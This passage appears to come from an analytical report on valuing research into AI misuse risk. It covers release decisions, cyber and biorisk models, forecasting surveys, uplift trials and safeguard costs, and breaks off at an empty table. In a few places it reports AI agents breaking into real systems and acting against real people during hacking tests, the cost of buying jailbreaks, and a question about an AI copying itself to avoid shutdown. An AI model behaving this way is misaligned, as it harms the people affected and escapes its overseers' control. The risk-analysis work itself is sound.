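Felli and Hazen had to choose probability distributions for the parameters, using the ranges in the original study, and they assumed that the parameters were independent. Different distributions could have produced a different ranking. They leave the decision-maker to decide how large a gain matters. For the AI developer, a natural cut-off is the cost of the cheapest study that could reveal the parameter. Because the analyst can't simply add the values of separate findings, the cut-off should apply to groups of parameters as well as single ones.

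### The same finding under a risk limit

Changing the decision rule can change the ranking, and even the direction in which a finding pushes the choice. Suppose again that the developer must pick the cheapest option that keeps expected misuse losses below 50. B meets this limit with losses of 41.6, so both rules lead to the same choice before any research. They can part ways afterwards:

| What the developer learns | Lowest expected total cost | Cheapest option with expected misuse losses below 50 |
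|---|---|---|
| Misuse loss is 300 | C | C |
| Misuse loss is 20 | A | A |
| Safeguards stop 90% | B | B |
| Safeguards stop 30% | A | C |
| Background crime is 100 or 2,100 | B | B |

The rules produce different choices only when the safeguards turn out to be weak. The same red-team report could then lead one company to remove its safeguards and another to cancel its release.

The limit also changes the switching values. B is now the right choice only if the probability of the high loss is between 0.107 and 0.375, and the safeguards must stop at least 52% of the expected loss instead of 38%. An estimate that was safely inside the old range may be outside the new one. If the limit applied to all crime instead of the losses from misusing the model, the background crime would matter too, because its expected value of 1,100 would put every option over the limit.

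### What SaferAI's nine cyber models show

SaferAI has used both Shapley attribution and delta on AI risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the group's six-step method to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates annual losses without useful AI, with the best AI of October 2025, and with an AI that can solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The best scores at the time were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

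The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small firms. That model alone had ten uncertain factors at five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight models, the team used simulated experts, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five different specialists. A human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

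With the AI available at the time, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine models and below it in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but part of the decrease comes from their uncertainty ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such ranges lower the average when the baseline has a long upper tail.

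In the Shapley analysis, none of the four main factors (number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage per attack) dominated across the models. A factor that explained most of the change in one model could explain little in another, or reduce losses. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor. The delta scores were similar for all four factors, and knowing any one factor would leave much of the uncertainty about total losses.

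The delta scores don't show that all four deserve equal research, or that no mitigation stands out, because they concern total losses, including those that would occur without AI, and the models contain no release options to compare. The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so refusals, monitoring and customer checks have no effect in them. The team justifies this assumption by noting that people can still get past the safeguards of leading AI models. It suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access, so that the calculation could include the developer's safeguards. The models also leave out new defences by victims, because the team expects attackers to adopt AI faster.

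Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. For example, the models suggest that AI helps most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage. A company could first check those steps for weak defences, and an evaluator could check them for missing tests. Neither would know from the models alone which defence to buy.

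Even the relative results may depend on who supplied the estimates. In the one model that both groups worked on, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total losses could be more than ten times as large when calculated from the human experts' estimates.

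This could distort the Shapley shares. SaferAI calculates them from logarithms because its factors multiply. Suppose human experts expect AI to make attempts five times as frequent and success 1.5 times as likely. Attempts then get 80% of the credit. If simulated experts agree about success but put the multiplier for attempts 70% lower, at 1.5, the two shares become equal. The apparent lack of a dominant factor might therefore be partly due to the simulated experts, although nobody knows whether the human estimates are closer to the truth.

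A tenfold disagreement about losses could also matter more to a release decision than the ranking of the factors. In the worked example, B is the best choice only if the expected misuse loss is between about 67 and 275, a roughly fourfold range. If two groups of experts give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, at least one estimate must fall outside that range.

Cybench, one of the benchmarks, has also become less useful since October 2025. According to AI World, Claude Mythos Preview solved every Cybench task on the first attempt, and Anthropic had already said the benchmark was "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released Claude Opus 4.6. For the factors tied to Cybench, the relevant estimate is now the one for an AI that solves every task. Two models with perfect scores get the same estimate, even if one is much better at hacking.

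This happened unusually fast. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a wider shift away from isolated, predictable challenges, which no longer capture how the best systems behave in realistic settings. To keep using the SaferAI models, an analyst would have to link them to harder tests and ask the experts again.

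### Questions that change beliefs

The Forecasting Research Institute uses the term "value of information" in a different sense. Its researchers wanted to find the near-term events that would be most informative about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000.

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions. Each interviewee named events that were reasonably likely and would substantially change their estimate of the risk. The team turned these events into 75 precise forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters answered all of them quickly, then spent about 20 minutes on each question in a smaller set.

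To score a question, the team needed three forecasts from each person. These were the probability of extinction, P(U), the probability of the near-term event, P(c), and the probability of extinction if that event happens, P(U | c). The formula is:

VOI = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a new forecast q is from the old forecast p:

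D(q, p) = q × ln(q / p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The team then divided VOI by its maximum, the entropy of the original forecast, −p × ln p − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p). The result is the share of the person's uncertainty about extinction that the answer is expected to remove.

Among questions that will have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. The highest score for any date was 6.34%, for a question about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond effectively. The best popular question scored 0.28%. This supports the interview method, but the popular questions were a weak comparison because nobody had chosen them to predict extinction. The averages could also depend on one forecaster. For example, the top question for 2030, about AI systems cutting many people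 off from their money, voting or the internet, got much of its score from one forecaster. For every question, at least one forecaster learned little or nothing from it.

The score measures a change in belief, and its formula includes no options, costs or decision rule. The score is 27% for the developer's study when a high misuse loss replaces extinction and a warning is the near-term event. If every cost and loss were a thousand times larger, the score would still be 27%, but the study's EVSI would rise from $7.28 million to $7.28 billion.

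A study that is right only 65% of the time would score 6.3%, about the same as the best question in *Conditional Trees*. But the developer would choose B whatever the study found, so its value to the decision is zero.

A question can also score zero and still be useful for a decision. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a published set of data and code, includes a forecaster called Eve who puts the risk of extinction at 3%. She sees a 15% chance that, before 2030, AI will play a part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks and a breach will kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her estimate of extinction would stay at 3% if both happened, so the question scores zero, but a hospital deciding how much to spend on network security would find the answer very useful.

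The score also has no sign, so an event that raises the risk can score the same as one that lowers it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why the experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems cut people off in this way as if they did not. Such a warning might instead lower the risk by frightening governments into acting. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In another of their studies, a similar group expected a series of deadly warnings to lower the risk. A government needs to know which effect is larger, and these forecasts already include a guess about how governments will respond.

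McCaslin and colleagues see finding good questions as the first stage of their work. They propose a later stage in which forecasters estimate what particular policies would cost and how much they would lower the risk. Those estimates would supply the options the formula leaves out.

### Disagreements that may not matter

The Forecasting Research Institute's other study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), used similar scores to look for the source of a disagreement. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and debate, neither group had moved much towards the other. The typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%.

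The researchers also measured how much each near-term question was expected to narrow the gap. One of the best questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair of opponents. The worried group learned most from questions about alignment research, while the sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects did not seem to matter much to either group.

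That last finding seems to conflict with *Conditional Trees*, where a question about revenue from AI scored second among the superforecasters' questions for 2030. The two studies are not independent, since all eight superforecasters who rated the questions in *Conditional Trees* had taken part in the debate. The groups are also so small that the exact order of the questions probably means little.

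Closing the gap might not change what anyone does. Suppose a measure would cost $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk, whichever group is right about how large the risk is. The worried participant would support it if preventing a catastrophe is worth more than $500 billion. The sceptic's threshold would be $83 trillion, which is less than a year of world output. Both would probably pay, so a question that brought their forecasts closer together would have no value for this decision. If the measure cost $10 trillion instead, the thresholds would be $500 trillion and $83,000 trillion, and the choice could easily depend on whose forecast is right.

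## Estimating how much each mitigation lowers the risk

The last example assumed a measure that removes a tenth of the risk, but in practice an analyst has to estimate that share. To choose between mitigations, the analyst needs to know how much harm each one prevents, what it costs, how long it keeps working and how much of its effect another mitigation already provides. The total risk matters less, because harm that occurs under every option cancels out of the comparison, as the background crime did. SaferAI's cyber models can't show how much harm each mitigation would prevent, because they leave out safeguards and victims' new defences.

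### How safeguards overlap

Suppose the developer is considering account monitoring and identity checks, and each would stop half of the 200 break-ins that its new model adds every year. If an attack that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the other, a quarter of the break-ins remain, causing $25 million in losses. If both safeguards stop the same attacks, half remain, causing $50 million in losses. And if each stops exactly the attacks that the other misses, none remain. In general, if the safeguards stop shares a and b on their own, and c is the share that both would stop, then:

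Share remaining = 1 − a − b + c

Real safeguards often fail against the same people. Suppose half of attacks come from careless groups and half from careful ones, and each safeguard stops 80% of the careless groups' attacks but only 20% of the careful groups'. Each safeguard then stops half of all attacks. Together they let through 4% of the careless groups' attacks and 64% of the careful groups', or 34% overall. Adding identity checks to monitoring therefore prevents $16 million in losses, rather than the $25 million it would prevent if the safeguards failed independently. If the checks cost $20 million a year, assuming independence would make them look worth buying when they are not.

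Safeguards can also reinforce each other. Suppose a filter blocks a dangerous request 99% of the time, each attempt is independent, and an attacker needs only one answer. An attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it. If the developer closes the account after ten blocked requests and identity checks keep the attacker from opening another, the chance falls below 10%. The filter does little against a persistent attacker without account closures, which in turn depend on the filter to detect the attempts.

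Estimating the effect of a package of safeguards is therefore safer than adding up their separate effects. Five safeguards make 32 possible packages, which is too many to ask experts about. The analyst can instead take the safeguards in the order the developer would adopt them and ask what each would add to those already in place.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) applied this kind of question to biological weapons by surveying 46 experts and 22 superforecasters about large language models (LLMs). Of the experts, 59% had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. Participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, then revised the estimate under 13 scenarios, each assuming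 that AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026.

The median expert put the risk at 0.3% at baseline and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most participants did not expect AI to match that team until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. By their own answers, the experts should then have raised their forecasts about fivefold, though they might instead have decided that the test was a weaker sign of danger than they had thought.

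For the questions about mitigations, participants assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. In the 50% case, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The institute then added two measures to the scenario. Developers of the most advanced models would have to keep the weights (the files needed to run a model) private and protect the models against jailbreaks. The major economies would also require companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. With both measures in place, the median fell to 0.4%. In the 10% case, the measures brought the risk close to the baseline.

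The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is 0.85 percentage points, or at least 850 expected deaths a year. This reduction is more useful for choosing a policy than the remaining 0.4%, but it describes both measures together, and no single developer can carry out both. If compulsory DNA screening would bring the risk down to 0.5% by itself, the developers' measures would lower it by only another 0.1 points. Screening would likewise add only 0.1 points if the developers' measures would reach 0.5% by themselves.

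The difference between two medians can also misrepresent what most experts think. Suppose three experts put the risk without mitigations at 0.5%, 1.25% and 4%, and the risk with them at 0.4%, 1.15% and 0.3%. The medians are 1.25% and 0.4%, as in the study, but two of the three experts expect the mitigations to lower the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. An analyst should calculate the reduction for each expert before summarising the group.

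The institute's charts show confidence intervals for the median, which indicate how precisely the survey measured the middle opinion, not how much the experts disagreed. A later survey by the institute, described below, gives a better idea of the disagreement. A quarter of its forecasters put the risk of a similar outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

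### Why a single overall forecast is less useful

An overall forecast of risk includes a guess about which mitigations people will adopt. Suppose one expert thinks that the annual risk is 0.4% with mitigations and 1.25% without them, and sees an 80% chance that governments and developers will adopt them. That expert's overall forecast is 0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 1.25%, or 0.57%. Another expert also forecasts 0.57% but thinks the mitigations would make no difference. Only the first expert has a reason to support them, but a reader can't tell this from the overall forecasts. A government might conclude from the low figure that the mitigations are unnecessary, when the first expert's forecast is low partly because it assumes they will probably be adopted.

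Conditional forecasts avoid this problem, but the wording of the question matters. An expert told that governments have made DNA screening compulsory might infer that something alarming prompted the decision, and raise their forecast of the risk. The institute limited this effect by specifying what AI could do before asking about mitigations. The safest question is what would happen if a government imposed the measure and nothing else changed.

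### The update after a laboratory trial

In the update, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before and after they learned the result of a randomised trial. In the trial, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed.

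The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) found that 6.6% of the internet group and 5.2% of the AI group did, which is not a statistically significant difference. The trial had only nine successes, so the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect is wide, running from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Among participants who stayed for the whole study, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without. The models tested are also more than a year old.

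Of the 65 forecasters who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the other group succeeded, the median forecast was 0.7%. So the forecasters thought that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, presumably because skill is only one of the obstacles.

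The update included no questions about mitigations, so we don't know whether the trial changed anyone's view of them. If AI gives novices little help in the laboratory, it adds little risk for AI safeguards to remove, while DNA screening would still reduce the baseline risk. A version of the trial with a third group that used the same models with safeguards switched on could directly measure how much of any uplift the safeguards remove.

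### From an uplift result to an estimate of harm

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) connects a trial result to the risk with an explicit model. The model covers "lone wolf" attackers (individuals or very small groups) who cause an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. For each of three groups (biology PhDs with laboratory experience, science graduates and everyone else), it multiplies the number of people by the share who could make a virus, the share who could overcome the practical obstacles and the share who would try in a given year. It then adds the results for the three groups and multiplies the sum by the chance that the virus spreads and by the number of deaths if it does.

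The baseline risk is 0.15% a year. Righetti then supposes that a trial finds that AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus, and that AI can also help them write a satisfactory plan of attack. Without further mitigations, the risk rises to about 1% a year, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At $8.75 million per life, a value used by US emergency planners, the additional deaths are equivalent to a loss of about $100 billion a year.

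Much of the increase comes from effects that the trial would not measure. A rough calculation with the model's central values gives slightly different totals from the published simulation, but shows where the increase comes from:

| What changes | Annual risk of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' success in the laboratory rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| PhDs' success also doubles, and other people's rises tenfold | 0.69% |
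| Graduates and other people also become twice as likely to try | 1.14% |

The trial result accounts for about a third of the increase. Nearly half comes from assuming that more people will attempt an attack once they know AI can help, an effect Righetti considers especially hard to estimate. A safeguard could therefore prevent much of the harm by convincing would-be attackers that the AI won't help them, even if some could bypass it.

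Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Some of their 90% ranges for the same parameter did not overlap. The group's median risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, which the report treats as close to its own result. But a safeguard on AI can remove only the increase in risk, and the estimates of that increase differ more. Among the six experts, median expected deaths rose by 2,000, from 5,000 to 7,000, while Righetti estimated an increase of 12,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates before giving theirs, and the superforecasters had taken part in the institute's 2025 study, so their answers are only partly independent evidence.

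This sixfold gap may not matter when deciding whether to adopt a cheap safeguard, such as a filter. A filter that prevented half of the added deaths would be worth about $50 billion a year using Righetti's figures and about $9 billion using the experts', and it would probably cost far less than either amount. The gap could matter a great deal when deciding whether to withhold a model whose benefits are worth $20 billion a year.

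The published estimates describe different events and different kinds of AI assistance:

| Forecasters | Event | Assumed AI capability | Median or central annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths | Half of non-experts can make influenza virus | 0.3% to 1.25%, or 0.4% with both mitigations |
| Forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Five times as many novices succeed in a trial | 0.3% to 0.7% |
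| Righetti | Lone-wolf epidemic, at least 10,000 deaths | 10% more science graduates can make influenza virus, and AI helps plan the attack | 0.15% to about 1% |

The three estimates in the table are of different quantities. The surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute include accidents and attacks by organised groups, which Righetti leaves out. The confidence interval from the Active Site trial extends to an uplift of about 10 percentage points, the size that Righetti's scenario requires, although the trial used different tasks and a shorter deadline.

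*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) takes a similar approach to a different threat. It models data-destroying worms, which are programs that spread from computer to computer, similar to the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017. Because it estimates harm from test results on hacking, it can't corroborate the epidemic figures. The mitigations also differ, since a software update can fix the flaw that a worm uses, while DNA screening acts before a virus exists.

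### Measuring the attacker's costs

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes estimating how much AI lowers the cost of each phase of a cyberattack. The Google DeepMind team first selected seven common types of attack, based on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks. To see where attackers spend their effort, it then asked ten of Google's offensive security experts how many working days a colleague of average skill would need for each phase of 13 famous attacks if they repeated them without AI, plus direct expenses. The team converted the days to money at $500,000 a year and defined a bottleneck as any phase that accounts for at least 10% of the total cost.

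Preparing the malicious software was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 attacks and took 36% of the resources on average. Gathering information about the target was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installing the software on the victim's machines took only 3%. If AI halved the resources needed to prepare the software, the whole attack would take 18% fewer resources, but even eliminating the work of installation would save only 3%. A developer could therefore start with safeguards against requests for malicious software.

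The second half of the method is less complete. Rodriguez and colleagues intended to measure the time and effort saved at each bottleneck, but they instead report the share of hacking challenges that an AI model solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now long out of date, solved 11 of 50. Its success rate was 30% for developing malicious software and 6% for exploiting flaws. A solved challenge shows that the AI can do a task, but the saving also depends on how long the attacker would have needed without it.

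The analyst must also estimate how many more attacks criminals would launch if attacks became 18% cheaper. Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate probabilities because costs combine time, money and knowledge, which are hard to express in one unit. They concede that cost may give a simpler idea of uplift, and regard the two approaches as complementary. Costs for a skilled Google employee may also be a poor guide to novices' costs, because novices can't complete some phases without help, however much they spend.

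Cost is a good measure for judging safeguards because a safeguard works partly by making attacks more expensive. The amount it adds is limited by the cheapest way around it. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 without AI and $75,000 with it. A filter that blocked every malicious request would add $25,000 if attackers had no way around it. If an attacker can buy a working jailbreak for $4,000 per attack, the filter adds only $4,000.

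### What researchers have measured and what experts have judged

Evidence on safeguards usually covers only one of the steps between blocking a request and preventing an attack. For instance, the jailbreak tests on Claude Fable 5 don't measure how many attackers would give up.

Safeguards appeared less effective in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Novices with access to AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those without it. Scale AI, which helped run the study, reports that nearly 90% of participants found no meaningful barrier to obtaining information with potentially dangerous uses. That figure describes participants' experience with the models in the study, and it doesn't show how many of them could have carried out an attack or how newer safeguards would perform. Since novices did much better on the computer than in the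 laboratory trial, an analyst should use the two results for different steps of the risk model rather than average them.

Account checks work better against some people than others. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that insiders, such as employees of a trusted laboratory, bypass verification and monitoring, so safeguards on the model do less to stop them. It also says that organised groups are likely to turn information into action more easily than lone attackers. These are expert judgements, but they show that the analyst needs to estimate the share of the added harm that comes from people who would pass the check. If verified access stops 95% of outsiders and 10% of insiders, it prevents 86.5% of the harm when insiders cause a tenth of it, but only 52.5% when they cause half.

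The Forecasting Research Institute's experts judged the effect of legally required DNA screening combined with AI safeguards. Existing rules cover less than that scenario. According to a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, US rules improve screening for federally funded research but don't bind every private supplier, which leaves weak suppliers for attackers to exploit. If 90% of suppliers screen orders, the measure may stop far fewer than 90% of attackers, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't. The analyst has to estimate how many attackers would find one without being detected.

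Companies can measure faster software patching by counting how many flaws they repair and how quickly. The number of break-ins this prevents depends on whether attackers would have used those flaws, and on what they do instead. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a research worm that adapts its attack to each target. A single patch can stop a worm that relies on one flaw, but an adaptive worm can look for another way in.

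Safeguards can also slow defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), an industry report, says developers must weigh their models' benefits to defenders, because many hacking skills are useful to both attackers and defenders. In the worked example, better refusals cost $2 million and prevent 40 break-ins a year, worth $20 million. If the same refusals also kept security teams from fixing flaws, and those flaws led to more than 36 break-ins a year, the developer would do better without the refusals.

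### When attackers can switch to another model

A safeguard on one model lowers the risk less if attackers can get similar help elsewhere. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't monitor what they do. The worm that Guan and colleagues describe ran on such models. The Forecasting Research Institute's mitigated forecast of 0.4% assumes that the most advanced models have closed weights, so it largely leaves out this problem.

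The analyst has to include the alternatives available to attackers in the baseline. Suppose the developer's model would add four break-ins per criminal group compared with using no AI, but an available open-weight model would add three. A perfect safeguard would then prevent one break-in per group, or $25 million in losses across the fifty groups. If the baseline were attackers without AI, the estimate would be $100 million, and every safeguard would look four times as valuable as it is.

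If the open-weight model isn't available yet, the safeguard's value depends on how long it will make a difference. Adding account monitoring to better refusals costs the developer $13 million a year and prevents $40 million in losses a year. Suppose an equally capable open-weight model appears partway through the year, every group switches to it, and the developer has already paid for the whole year. The monitoring is then worth buying only if the model takes more than about 3.9 months to appear. If the developer can cancel the monitoring and stop paying when the model appears, the timing doesn't affect the choice, because the costs and benefits end together.

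In practice, some attackers will switch later than others or not at all, since running a large model takes money, hardware and some skill. The analyst can treat the share who switch as another parameter and find its switching value. If an equivalent open-weight model is available from the start and attackers who don't switch behave as before, monitoring is still worth its cost as long as less than 67.5% of the harm comes from groups that would switch. Murray and colleagues also recommend tracking the best open-weight models alongside the best closed ones when comparing risk estimates with real attacks, because the two kinds of model enable different uses.

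Switching between closed models creates a similar problem, but developers can solve it together. If two companies sell equally capable models and only one blocks criminals, the safeguard prevents almost no harm because the criminals can use the other model, whereas blocking them on both may prevent most of the added harm. A rule that covers both companies could therefore prevent far more harm than either company could alone, but no rule can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Only mitigations that don't depend on which AI the attacker uses, such as security keys, software updates and DNA screening, keep their value against those models.

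## Choosing which evaluation to run and when to stop

Parameters such as the share of attackers who would switch models are guesses until somebody measures them. An evaluation lets the developer replace one of those guesses with evidence before the decision is due, but it takes money and time. The analyst can therefore compare evaluations by weighing how much each one's evidence would help the decision against the money and time it would take.

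In the earlier release decision, the developer can release the model as it is (A), add safeguards (B) or withhold it (C). The annual misuse loss is $300 million with probability 0.3 or $20 million with probability 0.7. Without further information, B is the best choice.

### Comparing candidate tests

For each test, the analyst writes down the possible results, how likely each one is if the danger is real and if it isn't, what the developer would do after each, and the test's cost and delay. The table covers five invented tests of whether the misuse loss will be high. Each month of delay costs 3.

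| Test | Chance of a warning if the loss will be 300 | Chance of a warning if it will be 20 | Choice after a warning | Choice after no warning | EVSI | Cost | Delay | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90% | 60% | B | A | 3.64 | 0.1 | None | 3.54 |
| Expert red-teaming | 70% | 30% | B | A | 1.12 | 0.5 | Half a month | −0.88 |
| The earlier one-month study | 80% | 20% | B | A | 7.28 | 2 | 1 month | 2.28 |
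| The same study, done badly | 50% | 20% | B | B | 0 | 2 | 1 month | −5 |
| Large uplift trial | 95% | 5% | B | A | 16.52 | 6 | 4 months | −1.48 |

The large trial is by far the most informative, but its delay alone reduces the net benefit by 12. When the loss will be small, the benchmark gives a false alarm more than half the time, yet it has the highest net benefit because it is almost free and causes no delay. A warning from it doesn't change the decision, so its value comes from the 31% of cases with no warning. A model that fails even an easy test probably won't help criminals much.

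The developer can drop the badly done study from the list, because it would choose B whatever the result. With a detection rate of 50%, the absence of a warning still leaves a 21% chance of the high loss, which is above the switching value of 16.7%. If false alarms stay at 20% and d is the detection rate, then:

EVSI = 0.7 × 0.8 × 28 − 0.3 × (1 − d) × 140 = 15.68 − 42 × (1 − d)

In the formula, 28 is what the developer saves by dropping the safeguards when the loss is low, and 140 is what it loses by dropping them when the loss is high. If the study detects less than about 63% of high losses, the formula gives a negative number, so the developer ignores the study and the EVSI is zero. The study has to detect about 75% of high losses to also cover its cost and the delay.

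The formula also helps with designing the test. Raising the 80% study's detection rate by ten percentage points would add 4.2 to its value, while lowering its false alarm rate by ten points would add just under 2.

### When to stop testing

After each result, the analyst recalculates the value of the remaining tests, and the developer stops when none of them is worth its cost and delay. Suppose the developer starts with the benchmark, and that the errors of the benchmark and the one-month study are unrelated. If the benchmark gives a warning, the chance of the high loss rises from 30% to 39%. The study would then be worth 2.68, which is less than its total cost of 5, including the delay, so the developer should stop and choose B.

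If there is no warning, the chance falls to about 10% and A becomes the best choice. The study is now worth 5.78, so the developer should run it before dropping the safeguards. The reassuring result justifies more testing than the alarming one because it moves the developer towards the option with the larger possible loss.

Douglas Hubbard, a measurement consultant, uses a rougher rule. According to a summary of his book *How to Measure Anything*, he often aims to spend 10% of the EVPI on a measurement, and sometimes as little as 2% on very large projects. He starts small because the first observations often reveal a lot and change the value of continuing. In the worked example, the EVPI of 34.6 gives a budget of 0.7 to 3.5. The one-month study fits that budget, but the rule leaves out the cost of delay.

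A developer who judges tests one at a time can stop too early. Two independent runs of the study with the 50% detection rate are worth 2.04 together, although either run alone is worth nothing. If neither gives a warning, the chance of the high loss falls to 14%, which is low enough for the developer to drop the safeguards. The second run adds nothing if it would miss the danger for the same reason as the first.

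The developer can also stop too late, by testing until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose it repeats the 80% study up to three times and drops the safeguards as soon as one run gives no warning. If the loss will be 300, there is a 49% chance that at least one of three independent runs misses it. Under this rule, the average total cost, excluding the studies themselves, is about 1 higher than choosing B without testing. To avoid this, the developer can fix the number of runs in advance and count every result.

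### Benchmarks, red-teaming, trials and incidents

Different kinds of evaluation inform different parameters. Benchmarks are easy to rerun on each new model, but Murray and colleagues call them imperfect proxies, partly because one score may reflect several capabilities. Hard benchmarks are also expensive to build. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 tasks that each take a skilled person 32 hours. Having two people attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million, on top of the cost of writing the tasks.

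Expert red-teaming can show how much work it takes to get past a safeguard. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. This could still be a small obstacle for a criminal group. At $250 an hour, eight hours of a specialist's time costs $2,000, and the group may be able to use the same jailbreak in many attacks.

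An uplift trial is the most direct way to measure how much AI helps people, but it is slow. The Active Site laboratory trial described earlier used about 22,600 hours of participants' time. It ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, too late to affect the release of the models it tested.

Incident data cover real attackers and real losses, but they mostly arrive after release, so they are better suited to deciding whether to keep, tighten or remove a safeguard. They are much more useful for frequent crimes such as ransomware than for rare catastrophes. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on the risk. The limit is loose, because even 50 years without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 6%, and the forecasts in the previous section were mostly around 1% or less.

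Incident counts also depend on how thorough the search is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

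A test can itself cause harm, as those incidents show. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of the institute's hacking tests. The institute paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations and did not resume most of its testing until around October 1. An analyst deciding whether to run such a test should count the possible harm and delay against it.

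### What the uplift trials could have changed

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe the largest recent trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team tested an Amazon model before its release. For hacking, *Beyond Automation* (2026) recruited people to do penetration testing, which means breaking into a network with its owner's permission. The table compares these two with the biology trials from the previous section.

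| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Result | Decision it could have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
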